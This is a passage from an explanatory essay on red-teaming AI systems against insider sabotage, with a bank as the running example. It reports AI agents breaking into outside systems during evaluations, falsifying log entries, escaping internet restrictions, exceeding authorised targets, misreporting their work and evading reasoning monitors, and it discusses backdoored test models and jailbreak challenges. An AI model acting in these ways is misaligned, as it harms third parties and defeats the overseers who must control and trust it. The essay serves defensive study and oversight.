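4. Monitor the exercise while it is running. Claude broke into outside systems in 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so a person who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one. Software can read them all, but Irregular points out that a hacking test is full of activity that looks malicious. An alarm for any connection to an unlisted address is much simpler, because the organisers don't have to judge what the agent meant by it. The logs should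 come from outside the agent's reach. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all were minor and OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use.

5. Name a person who can stop the exercise, and say when they must. The staff who responded to OpenAI's alarm on 27 June had found the message board but let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of their alert.

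6. Prepare to notify anyone affected. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and it notified the organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying all three incidents. The two it could reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. AISI worked with GitHub, the site where its agents had been active, to remove what they had left there and warn users. The bank should have contact details ready for its suppliers and should agree in advance which logs it will hand over.

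AISI and Irregular both argue that isolation makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. The bank has an easier choice, because its dishonest employee only has to alter records on an internal system. The bank can copy the software he would need into the replica and keep the replica offline.

### What the companies changed

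Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised wider monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing firms, and began arranging a review by METR. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training.

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that had caused most of the damage, and of other models derived from it. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in training and tests where they use tools.

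These measures address the failures the companies described, but most of the evidence that they work comes from those companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents and whether the planned fixes would remove them. These investigations could take weeks or months. Outsiders have had more opportunity to check since October 2026. METR's staff inside Anthropic may examine incidents, and METR found new vulnerabilities in a two-person exercise at OpenAI, which suggests the repairs were incomplete.

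### Building a harmful model to test defences

To test whether its auditors can find a secret loyalty, a team needs a model that has one, so it may have to create the kind of model it is supposed to prevent. Researchers already build such models for auditing studies.

The reason to build corrupt models deliberately is to test defences on them. If auditors examine only clean models, they can measure false alarms but not how often they would catch a corrupt one. They can't wait for real examples, because nobody knows whether any major product contains a secret loyalty. Easy test models aren't enough, since Sheshadri and colleagues would have greatly overestimated how well their auditor worked if they had not also trained models to resist confessing.

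The case against training a model to do harm is that someone could steal it, a copy could leak, or it could do harm by accident. The danger of an accident is hard to dismiss after the 2026 incidents, in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies even though they still had their safety training and nobody had given them a harmful purpose. A model trained to commit sabotage might have been more likely to do damage once it was outside the test environment.

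Copies are also hard to track. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down the whole family of research models. They then found another checkpoint in use, which they shut down on 29 July. Even text from a harmful model can be dangerous, because a related model trained on it could pick up the harmful trait through subliminal learning. A saboteur on the team could also present a real attack as approved research.

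How serious these dangers are depends on what the team builds. A thief would gain little from a small model that gives the wrong opening time for a branch, but could immediately use a highly capable model that looks for ways to defraud pensioners. The team rarely needs to build a model like that. The test has to be realistic in how well the model hides its purpose, but the purpose can be trivial. For example, the bank could train a model to recommend one fictional fund to customers with a certain surname, train it hard to deny this, and have its auditors look for the hidden behavior.

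Auditors who find a trivial hidden preference could still miss a broad hidden loyalty that affects thousands of decisions, because a model may learn to hide the two differently. The team can make the hidden purpose broader in stages while keeping the model weak and the customers fictional. It should not combine a highly capable model, a truly harmful purpose and access to real systems, because the possible damage would be out of proportion to what the team could learn from one test.

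Before training begins, the team should explain in writing why it could not answer its question with a less harmful model, and someone outside the team should approve the plan. The model should run only in an isolated environment. The team should also label everything it writes so that nobody uses it as training data. For storage, the team could follow the example of OpenAI, which moved its research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

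The approval should also limit the number of copies and set a date for deleting them. Suppose each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking each month (an invented figure). If the team keeps 20 copies for two years, the chance that at least one leaks is about 38%. With two copies for one month, it is 0.2%. The bank archives checkpoints of its real assistant, but it doesn't need to archive a deliberately harmful test model. It can keep the clean starting model and an encrypted copy of the training data, and use them to build a similar model if another test is worth the risk.

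## Acting on findings and deciding what to publish

The bank's red team got four of its six altered records past a colleague's review. Customers are no safer until the bank changes how its staff approve corrections. People can agree with a report and still not act on it for a year, so the bank should decide before the exercise how it will handle each finding. The table shows one procedure for doing this, applied to the approval problem.

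| Step | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Confirm it | The controller checks who approved the four records, and what they saw on the screen |
| Rate it | The safety team estimates how much the weakness helps the employee in the threat model |
| Name an owner and a deadline | The head of data has three weeks to close the gap |
| Fix it | A second reviewer compares each correction with the call centre's own copy |
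| Have the red team try again | The red team submits new records, altered in different ways |
| Record who accepts the remaining risk | A named executive signs a statement that expires after a year |

Confirmation matters because the right fix depends on the cause. If one overworked reviewer approved all four records, the bank may only need to share out the work. If four people made the same mistake, the approval form probably hides the change.

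The safety team can use its invented figures again to rate the finding. The weakness raised the employee's overall chance of success from 0.006 to about 0.04. If a corrupted assistant would cost customers $1 million, the expected loss rises from $6,000 to about $40,000. A $15,000 fix that brings the chance back down to 0.006 is worth buying.

The retest needs more than a handful of records. Suppose the red team submits six new altered records and the reviewers catch them all. If the reviewers still missed two-thirds of altered records, they would catch all six only once in 729 attempts, so their detection rate has almost certainly improved. But if they missed 39%, they would still catch all six about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than one in ten, the red team would have to submit 29 altered records and the reviewers would have to catch every one.

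Some risk will remain, and the person who accepts it shouldn't be the manager who saves money by not fixing it. The acceptance should expire early if the facts change, for example if the bank lets an AI system write the corrections.

Unlike an ordinary bug, deliberate harm may be the work of whoever is responsible for fixing it. If the blue team finds a change that isn't on the red team's sealed list, the bank should copy the evidence before anyone starts repairs. The safety team should take the case to the board committee, and the department concerned should learn about it only when the investigators are ready.

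A finding can also become a permanent test. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in products, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a model that passes this test may still fail others. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. A retest should therefore include attacks that the developer didn't have in mind when it fixed the problem.

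### Three exercises and what followed

Governments have run red-team exercises for much longer than AI companies have. Three American exercises ended very differently, even though the red team succeeded in all of them.

Banerjee and Aarne take as their model Eligible Receiver 97, a military exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked government networks in June 1997. The team gained full control of computers on more than 36 networks without inside information. The Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks in December 1998, and US Cyber Command began work in 2010.

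The exercise deserves some of the credit for these changes, but how much is debatable. In February 1998, real intruders, later found to be teenagers, broke into military computers, which was another reason to create a task force. Cyber Command came thirteen years after the exercise, so the common claim that the exercise led directly to it is too strong. Because parts of the exercise were simulated and much of the record is still classified, outsiders can't fully check the most dramatic claims, such as control over emergency telephone systems in nine cities.

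Millennium Challenge 2002 was a war game that cost $250 million and involved 13,000 troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red force. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance, then launched a surprise missile salvo that sank sixteen American warships in the simulation. The organisers suspended the game, refloated the ships and restarted it under tighter rules. They ordered the red force to turn on its anti-aircraft radar so the American side could destroy it, and not to shoot down certain approaching aircraft. The American side won, and Van Riper left the exercise in protest.

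The official report on the exercise acknowledged that the organisers constrained the red force "to the point where the end state was scripted". The dispute is over whether they were right to do so. General Peter Pace defended the restart, arguing that stopping on the first day would have wasted the other thirteen. Faults in the simulation had also placed the ships unrealistically close to the red force and weakened the ships' defences, so the sinking may not have been a fair result.

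Those are good reasons to start again, but they don't justify a military spokesman's claim that the game had validated the concepts it was testing, because the opponent in the second run was no longer free to choose its own moves. If the bank's red team wins on the first morning, the controller should write down that result and its causes before resetting anything, and report the second run separately.

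The third case is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose red team tried to smuggle weapons and explosives through airport security. After the attacks of September 2001, one of the team's leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, filed a whistleblower complaint. He said that the team had succeeded in most of its tests, that managers had told it not to write up some results or retest the worst airports, and that the FAA had begun to warn airports before supposedly secret tests.

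After the Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, reported in 2003 that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and that this had endangered the public. It is fair to say that the FAA ignored many of the team's warnings, but the investigation did not substantiate the claim that officials had deliberately suppressed its findings.

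It is also uncertain whether acting on the warnings would have prevented the attacks. The hijackers apparently relied on short knives, and the rules at the time allowed passengers to carry blades under four inches, so better screening for guns and bombs might not have stopped them. The case is still strong evidence for mandatory retests, because an organisation can't know whether anyone fixed its worst sites unless it tests them again.

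### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

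The public evidence is thin. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not name the evaluations. Outsiders don't know the scores or what score would have been good enough.

Jain described the trade-off behind the problem. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. But a model that keeps trying is also more likely to try something it has no permission to do. OpenAI had already seen this in the more serious Hugging Face case, where the agents came mainly from a model trained for persistence. In a separate incident on 20 September, involving a different model, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

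OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI therefore gave up a product launch and lost about seven weeks because of the findings, which is better evidence of a working procedure than a policy document would be.

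It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, relays OpenAI's own safety report, which found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The report compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last released model, rather than with the shelved GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved the model in those seven weeks.

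The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. I think he is right that similar scores are less reassuring than before, though nobody has measured how much less.

Nothing suggests that anyone planted the behaviour in GPT-6.1, so the case concerns accidental faults. It shows that internal tests can stop a release when a company's safety staff have enough influence. It provides little evidence about whether the same tests would detect sabotage, because a saboteur would try to make the model pass them.

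OpenAI had also set a condition for restarting work a month earlier. It resumed its largest paused training run on 28 August, after its new safety and security requirements were in place. A condition like this is useful because people can check whether the company has met it, which leaves less room for wishful thinking than "when we are confident" would have.

### When to withhold details

When an organisation finds a weakness, others may need to know about it, such as suppliers with the same fault. But a description that helps defenders can also help attackers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

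Pistono and Yampolskiy proposed a simple rule in their 2016 paper on malevolent AI. They withheld details of a design or method if those details met all three of these conditions:

- They would be useful to malefactors.
- They are not obvious.
- Nobody can fix the weakness quickly.

They also asked other researchers to publish concrete solutions before publishing the code that demonstrates a problem.

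The rule lets the bank publish a lot. It could report that hurried reviewers approve bad corrections, because any dishonest employee could guess this. It could describe a badly configured storage system once an engineer had fixed it. It would withhold an unusual method of getting poisoned records past every known filter, at least until someone had a better filter.

Two of the conditions are hard to judge. An expert who has worked on an attack for six months may find it obvious when few others would, and a researcher who is proud of it may think it less obvious than it is. "Quickly" is also undefined. The bank could ask two outside specialists to reconstruct the attack from a one-paragraph summary. If both succeed within an afternoon, withholding the details offers little protection.

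Computer security researchers use coordinated disclosure to decide when to publish. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, they agree on a date, and the finder publishes after the maker has had a chance to release a fix. The emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. The finder usually publishes on the agreed date even if there is no fix, which gives the maker a reason to hurry and users a chance to protect themselves in other ways.

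### A flaw that nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure works best when the maker can send every user a repair. A developer that has published its model's weights can't do that.

Suppose the bank discovers a backdoor in the open-weight model it downloaded: a particular phrase makes the model reveal customers' account details. The phrase is useful to criminals and far from obvious, and nobody can repair the copies already on other people's computers. Under Pistono and Yampolskiy's rule, the bank should withhold the phrase, and it should do so forever because those copies will never be repairable.

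Keeping a backdoor's trigger phrase secret seems wrong to me. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows the phrase, so secrecy leaves the one person who has shown bad intent free to use it. Other organisations could protect themselves by filtering the phrase or switching to another model, but only if someone tells them about it.

The choice depends largely on how fast those organisations would react. Suppose 1,000 of them use the model and only the saboteur knows the phrase, so there are 1,000 possible pairs of attacker and victim. If the bank publishes the phrase, 20 more criminals might learn it, while 900 organisations stop using the model. The remaining 100 then face 21 attackers, giving 2,100 pairs. Publication reduces the number of pairs only if fewer than 48 organisations are still exposed. The figures are invented and the pairs aren't equally dangerous, but the calculation shows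 why the bank should help organisations switch before it publishes the phrase.

It could do this in stages:

1. Tell the model's developer privately, unless the developer is the suspect, in which case tell a regulator or a government AI institute.
2. Have the developer withdraw the file and offer a clean version.
3. Publish a warning with the hash of the affected file, so that users can check for it without learning the phrase. The warning should also name the model's known derivatives, because further training changes the hash.
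4. Publish the phrase on a fixed date, such as 90 days later, so that the remaining users can filter it.
5. Keep back the poisoned training examples, which would teach others how to build the same backdoor and which users don't need.

The bank should decide differently if it finds an easy way to strip the refusals from the same model. A criminal would do this to his own copy, so other users couldn't block it even if they knew how it worked. The bank should keep the steps to itself but warn people that the safeguards are easy to remove, because they need to know this to judge the model's dangers. The original rule gives the right answer here, but it needs an exception for cases where the victims can protect themselves even though the maker can't repair the model.

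A company can also use the rule as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results by calling them too dangerous to publish. Someone outside the company should therefore see the full finding and be free to disagree publicly with the decision, as METR can with Anthropic's redactions.

### What developers have to report

In some cases the law requires the developer to report its findings to the authorities. The main rules in the European Union, California and New York apply to companies that develop the most capable models, so they would not cover the bank.

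| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, with details in a voluntary code of practice | Senate Bill 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What developers report | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to people | "Critical safety incidents" | A list of incidents similar to California's |
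| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Act still requires companies that haven't signed the code to report serious incidents without undue delay.

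California's definition is narrower on tampering. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

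If a saboteur planted a secret loyalty in a frontier model and the developer caught it before anyone was hurt, the developer might therefore have nothing to report under the category for altered weights. The break-in at Hugging Face also injured nobody, but it looks like the kind of breach the EU code covers.

These incident rules mostly don't cover findings from tests. California excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to provoke it, so OpenAI could probably have shelved GPT-6.1 without filing an incident report. OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about an earlier delay to Astra in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

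Developers do have to disclose some test results in other ways. Signatories of the EU code send the AI Office a report on each covered model, including its evaluations, normally before the model goes on the market. Large developers in California publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A model that a company abandons before release may never appear in the public summaries, so other developers could unknowingly repeat the company's mistake.

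## Judging whether teams and exercises reduce the risk

The bank has paid for a safety team, a two-week exercise and a second check on every correction. Its board will want to know whether customers are safer. That depends on four claims: exercises find faults, somebody fixes them, the fixes make attacks harder, and fewer people come to harm. Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, the bank has fixed its approval process, but that helps very little if the employee can alter the call centre's copy instead.

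The evidence for each claim is weaker than for the one before. Most of it concerns outsiders misusing finished models, so it applies only partly to someone who tampers with a model during training.

### Finding faults

All six public red-team exercises that Feffer and Sinha examined found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The models tested included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude.

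In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked several hundred crowdworkers to make chatbots behave badly. They released 38,961 attacks, the largest published collection among the six. Some participants, short of time, kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Even a huge number of successful attacks may therefore cover only a few weaknesses, a lesson that still applies although the models are long obsolete.

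A list of faults also doesn't show how many remain. The bank could estimate this by hiring two red teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose Team A finds ten weaknesses, Team B finds eight, and four are on both lists. Team B found 40% of Team A's weaknesses, so its eight findings are perhaps 40% of the total. That suggests there are about 20 weaknesses. The teams have found 14, so about six remain. If both teams look in the same places, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low.

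### Fixing them

Much less is publicly known about repairs. None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and Sinha found that developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. Developers also responded little to weaknesses that outside researchers reported. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that an attack that extracted training data was less likely to succeed. It did so only after the researchers published their work, 90 days after they first told the company.

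OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is a more encouraging case, but it doesn't show how often companies fix the problems their red teams find, and no developer seems to publish that figure. Companies' safety commitments are a poor substitute for that data. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but implementation can be mixed and outsiders find the commitments difficult to verify.

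The bank can measure this better with almost no extra work by counting how many findings it fixed by the deadline and how many of those fixes survived a second attack.

### The challenges to Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public evidence that fixes make attacks harder comes from Anthropic. People keep finding *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. It was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous subject, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

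Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of safeguards against jailbreaks. In the first, independent testers attacked a prototype over two months. The company offered up to $15,000 for one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In an automated test of that version with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, 86% worked on the unprotected model and 4.4% on the protected one.

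The other challenge was open to the public for a week in February 2025. Anthropic set eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on them. Four participants got through all eight, but only in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

Willison objected to the goal of the first challenge, because a method that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. I think he is right, because a criminal may need only one missing piece of information, and a contest that counts only complete success can hide many partial successes.

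Anthropic argued that the public challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have responded to the attacks. But real attackers can take longer than a week, and they won't report their successes to Anthropic.

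Further tests exposed two kinds of weakness in the original design, which screened questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned the system to read each answer together with its question, then reduced the computing it needed in two further steps. Paid red-teamers attacked each design with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method of attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. This partly meets Willison's objection, since an attack no longer had to work on every question to count.

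| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Methods that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers screened separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Read together, with a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

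The final version's rate is about a quarter of the original's, but it is based on only one discovered vulnerability. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, chance would give the final version one or none of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is stronger. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and if they were as vulnerable as the original, a result at least that good would occur only about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations assume that the attempts were independent and the testers equally skilled, which surely isn't true. Anthropic also changed the payments and questions over time, and the designs protected different models.

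According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design whose first check uses less compute, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore reflects the testers' skill and resources as well as the system's strength.

The final version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one, and used about a fortieth of the computing power of the first redesign. A company is more likely to keep a safeguard switched on if it uses little computing power and rarely annoys customers. The measurements are Anthropic's own, but the company published its failures as well as its successes. Testers found weaknesses, the company redesigned the safeguard, and testers attacked the new version, a cycle the bank should copy.

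### How long safeguards withstand experts

The UK's AISI tests models from several developers, so its results depend less on any one company's account of itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

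That roughly fortyfold increase matters a great deal for an impatient amateur, but a well-funded group could still do the work in a day. A comparison of two models also does not establish a trend for the whole industry.

AISI's and Anthropic's red-teaming hours are not comparable. Seven hours of an expert's time may reveal more than 700 hours from curious volunteers, so a total number of hours means little unless the developer also says who did the red-teaming and what tools and access they had.

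*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from developers' figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell but remained relatively high. The report also mentions a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

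### What 300 clean tries prove

Suppose the bank's testers try 300 times to make the assistant give dishonest advice, and fail every time. If the assistant gave such advice in 1% of tries, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for any clean result is 3 divided by the number of tries.

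A failure rate just below 1% means about 10,000 failures in a million conversations. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to one in a million, testers would need about three million tries without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If the testers tried ten wordings of each of 30 ideas, and the ten wordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, they have only 30 independent results. The limit then rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

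The 1% is an average over the kinds of question the testers asked, so it doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker. Someone who wants the assistant to fail will look for the questions where it fails most often, learn from each refusal, and reuse whatever works. The bank also can't tell from 300 clean tries whether the assistant has a backdoor whose trigger no tester used.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's first challenge, in which testers found no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady average rate, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. The later public challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. The systems and participants differed, but the two results are consistent.

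A test that finds no failures is more informative if the testers can adapt too. The bank should let them see why each attempt failed, give them time to try again, and report how long they took to succeed. It should also keep testing after release. Anthropic, for example, now runs an ongoing bounty for universal jailbreaks, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists testing the company's ability to detect these attacks as one of its aims.

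### Whether fewer people come to harm

Nobody has shown that red-teaming AI models reduces the number of victims. Bengio and colleagues say this is hard to establish because researchers lack good ways to measure how common and severe the emerging risks are, and have little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI. Developers also vary widely in how much they disclose.

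Attackers blocked by one company's safeguards can also switch to another model. Suppose better safeguards stop 90 of the 100 people who would have misused the company's model, but 60 of those 90 switch to an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The safeguards have then reduced the total number of attackers by only 30. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Displacement is probably a smaller problem for tampering by insiders. The bank's employee has access to one bank's training records, and he can't easily take his scheme to a competitor. An outsider who plants poisoned documents on the web has more possible targets, and the documents may end up in the training data of whichever developer filters least carefully.

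### Microsoft's vulnerability counts

Preventive safety work has a longer record in ordinary software than in AI. In 2004 Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its products. The process requires engineers to consider threats during design, use tools that look for dangerous code, and pass a security review before release. Microsoft then compared products from before and after the change.

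| Product | Released | Period counted | Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP | 2001 | First year | 119 |
| Windows Vista | 2006–07 | First year | 66 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 2000 | First three years | 34 |
| SQL Server 2005 | 2005 | First three years | 3 |

The fall was 45% for Windows and 91% for SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the new process isn't the only possible cause.

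People may have searched less hard for flaws in the newer products. Many customers were slow to adopt Vista, which made it a less attractive target. SQL Server 2000 got unusual attention after January 2003, when a worm called Slammer spread worldwide through a flaw in it. Researchers may also have sold some of the later flaws privately instead of disclosing them. Microsoft was improving its programming tools and rewriting old code during the same years, and might have done some of that without a formal lifecycle.

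The real improvement was probably larger than the figures show. Vista was a bigger program than XP, and far more people were looking for software flaws in 2007 than in 2001. Both differences would probably have raised the count if the quality of the code had stayed the same.

I think the lifecycle probably prevented many flaws, but we can't tell how many from these figures. A better comparison would include similar products from the same years that did not go through the process. The figures also don't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of doing more security work at any stage. Counting flaws doesn't measure how many people were harmed, since a single widely exploited flaw can do more damage than fifty that nobody exploits.

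The lifecycle also mainly guarded against honest mistakes. An engineer who wants to plant a flaw can learn which patterns the tools detect and avoid them. Microsoft's record therefore supports building security in from the start but provides little evidence about sabotage.

### What carries over to harm by design

The same limit applies to the classifier results. Anthropic's testers acted as customers trying to get forbidden help from a model that its developer wanted to be safe. A saboteur has different access and wants the model to behave normally until the right moment. A classifier that blocks questions about chemical weapons would not detect an assistant recommending the wrong investment fund.

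The bank can borrow these methods by offering its own staff a bounty for getting a harmless altered record past the reviewers, publishing the rules in advance, and repeating the contest after each repair. But it can't use the improvement in Anthropic's classifiers to estimate how much its own data controls will improve. The auditing games are closer to the bank's problem, but they measure whether auditors find what researchers planted, not whether a safety team deters or catches real saboteurs.

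### "Security theater"

Feffer and Sinha use "security theater" to mean public claims about red-teaming that reassure people without protecting them. Each exercise they studied covered only some of the possible faults, and its results depended on who took part and how much time they had. Companies followed no common standard for reporting what they tested, what it cost or what they fixed. A company can therefore announce that it has red-teamed a model without revealing much about the model's safety.

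The research they surveyed had a similar weakness. Of 104 papers on attacking or testing AI models, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive text. Only 19 focused on things nobody wants a model to do, such as revealing private information.

The best reply is that this objection applies to what developers claim about red-teaming, not to the exercise itself. Feffer and Sinha concede that companies may do effective work in private, and in their own cases red teams found real faults. A developer can answer the objection by publishing what it tested, how it defined success, what testers found, and what happened when they tried again. Cunningham and colleagues did most of this. Without these details, the statement "our model has undergone extensive red-teaming" still deserves the label.

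### Whose values, and whose labour

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) object that companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harm. They compare red-teaming with the early days of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers' instincts and underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4, most of them from cybersecurity or from teams that police online content.

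The criticism arguably applies less to tampering, because the test is narrower. The bank doesn't need a theory of harm to check whether somebody has secretly changed the assistant's declared purpose, and a more diverse panel wouldn't make a hash check more accurate. But the criticism still matters when people test the finished assistant. The employee has chosen the situation where a widow asks what to do with an inheritance, and a team of young engineers may never think to test that question.

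Gillespie and colleagues object that companies may hand the unpleasant work of red-teaming to contractors, often overseas, who have little protection. Employees have more security but may be unable to raise concerns publicly. Defenders of red-teaming can answer that somebody will see a model's worst output first, and that a trained, paid and willing tester is a better choice than an unsuspecting customer. This is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't justify bad working conditions. Gillespie and colleagues argue by analogy and don't present a study, so it remains unclear how common such conditions are.

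How testers are paid also affects what an exercise finds. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for its public challenge, or about $15 for each hour of effort, but all of it went to the four entrants who got through every level. Someone who had found a weakness that worked on only three questions had no financial reason to explain it. If the bank wants to hear about small weaknesses, it should pay for reports of them, and it should also pay testers for careful searches that find nothing.

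### The questions of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) recommended that AI researchers explore red-teaming and other methods from computer security. Its 26 authors included Yampolskiy and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. It also listed open questions about red teams, and the table paraphrases the main ones.

| Question in 2018 | Answer now |
|---|---|
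| What can AI developers learn from earlier exercises? | Mostly answered: protect the red team's freedom, record its first result, and test again after repairs |
| Can red teams detect most serious weaknesses, or are there too many ways to attack? | No sign that they can for finished models; unknown for tampering |
| Who should run the exercises, and what would make them do it? | Partly answered: companies use staff, outside evaluators and bounties, but few laws require any particular exercise |
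| What skills does an attacker need, and how many people have them? | The skills are fairly clear, the number of people is not |
| How can organisations make sure that people use the lessons? | Good procedures exist, with little evidence of how often companies follow them |
| How can they share lessons without helping attackers? | Coordinated disclosure works when the maker can repair the product; there is no settled rule for published weights |

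For anyone relying on a clean report, the most important question is whether the exercise would detect most of the serious weaknesses. The evidence from finished models is discouraging, since AISI's experts broke every system they tested, including systems that developers had already tested. Tampering with training data may be easier to control in one respect, because a bank can list everyone who can edit its records but not every sentence a customer might type.

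Four of the 339 participants in Anthropic's public jailbreaking challenge, about 1.2%, cleared every level. This gives a rough idea of how common the necessary skills are, but the participants chose to enter, so the figure is weak evidence of how many criminals could do the same.

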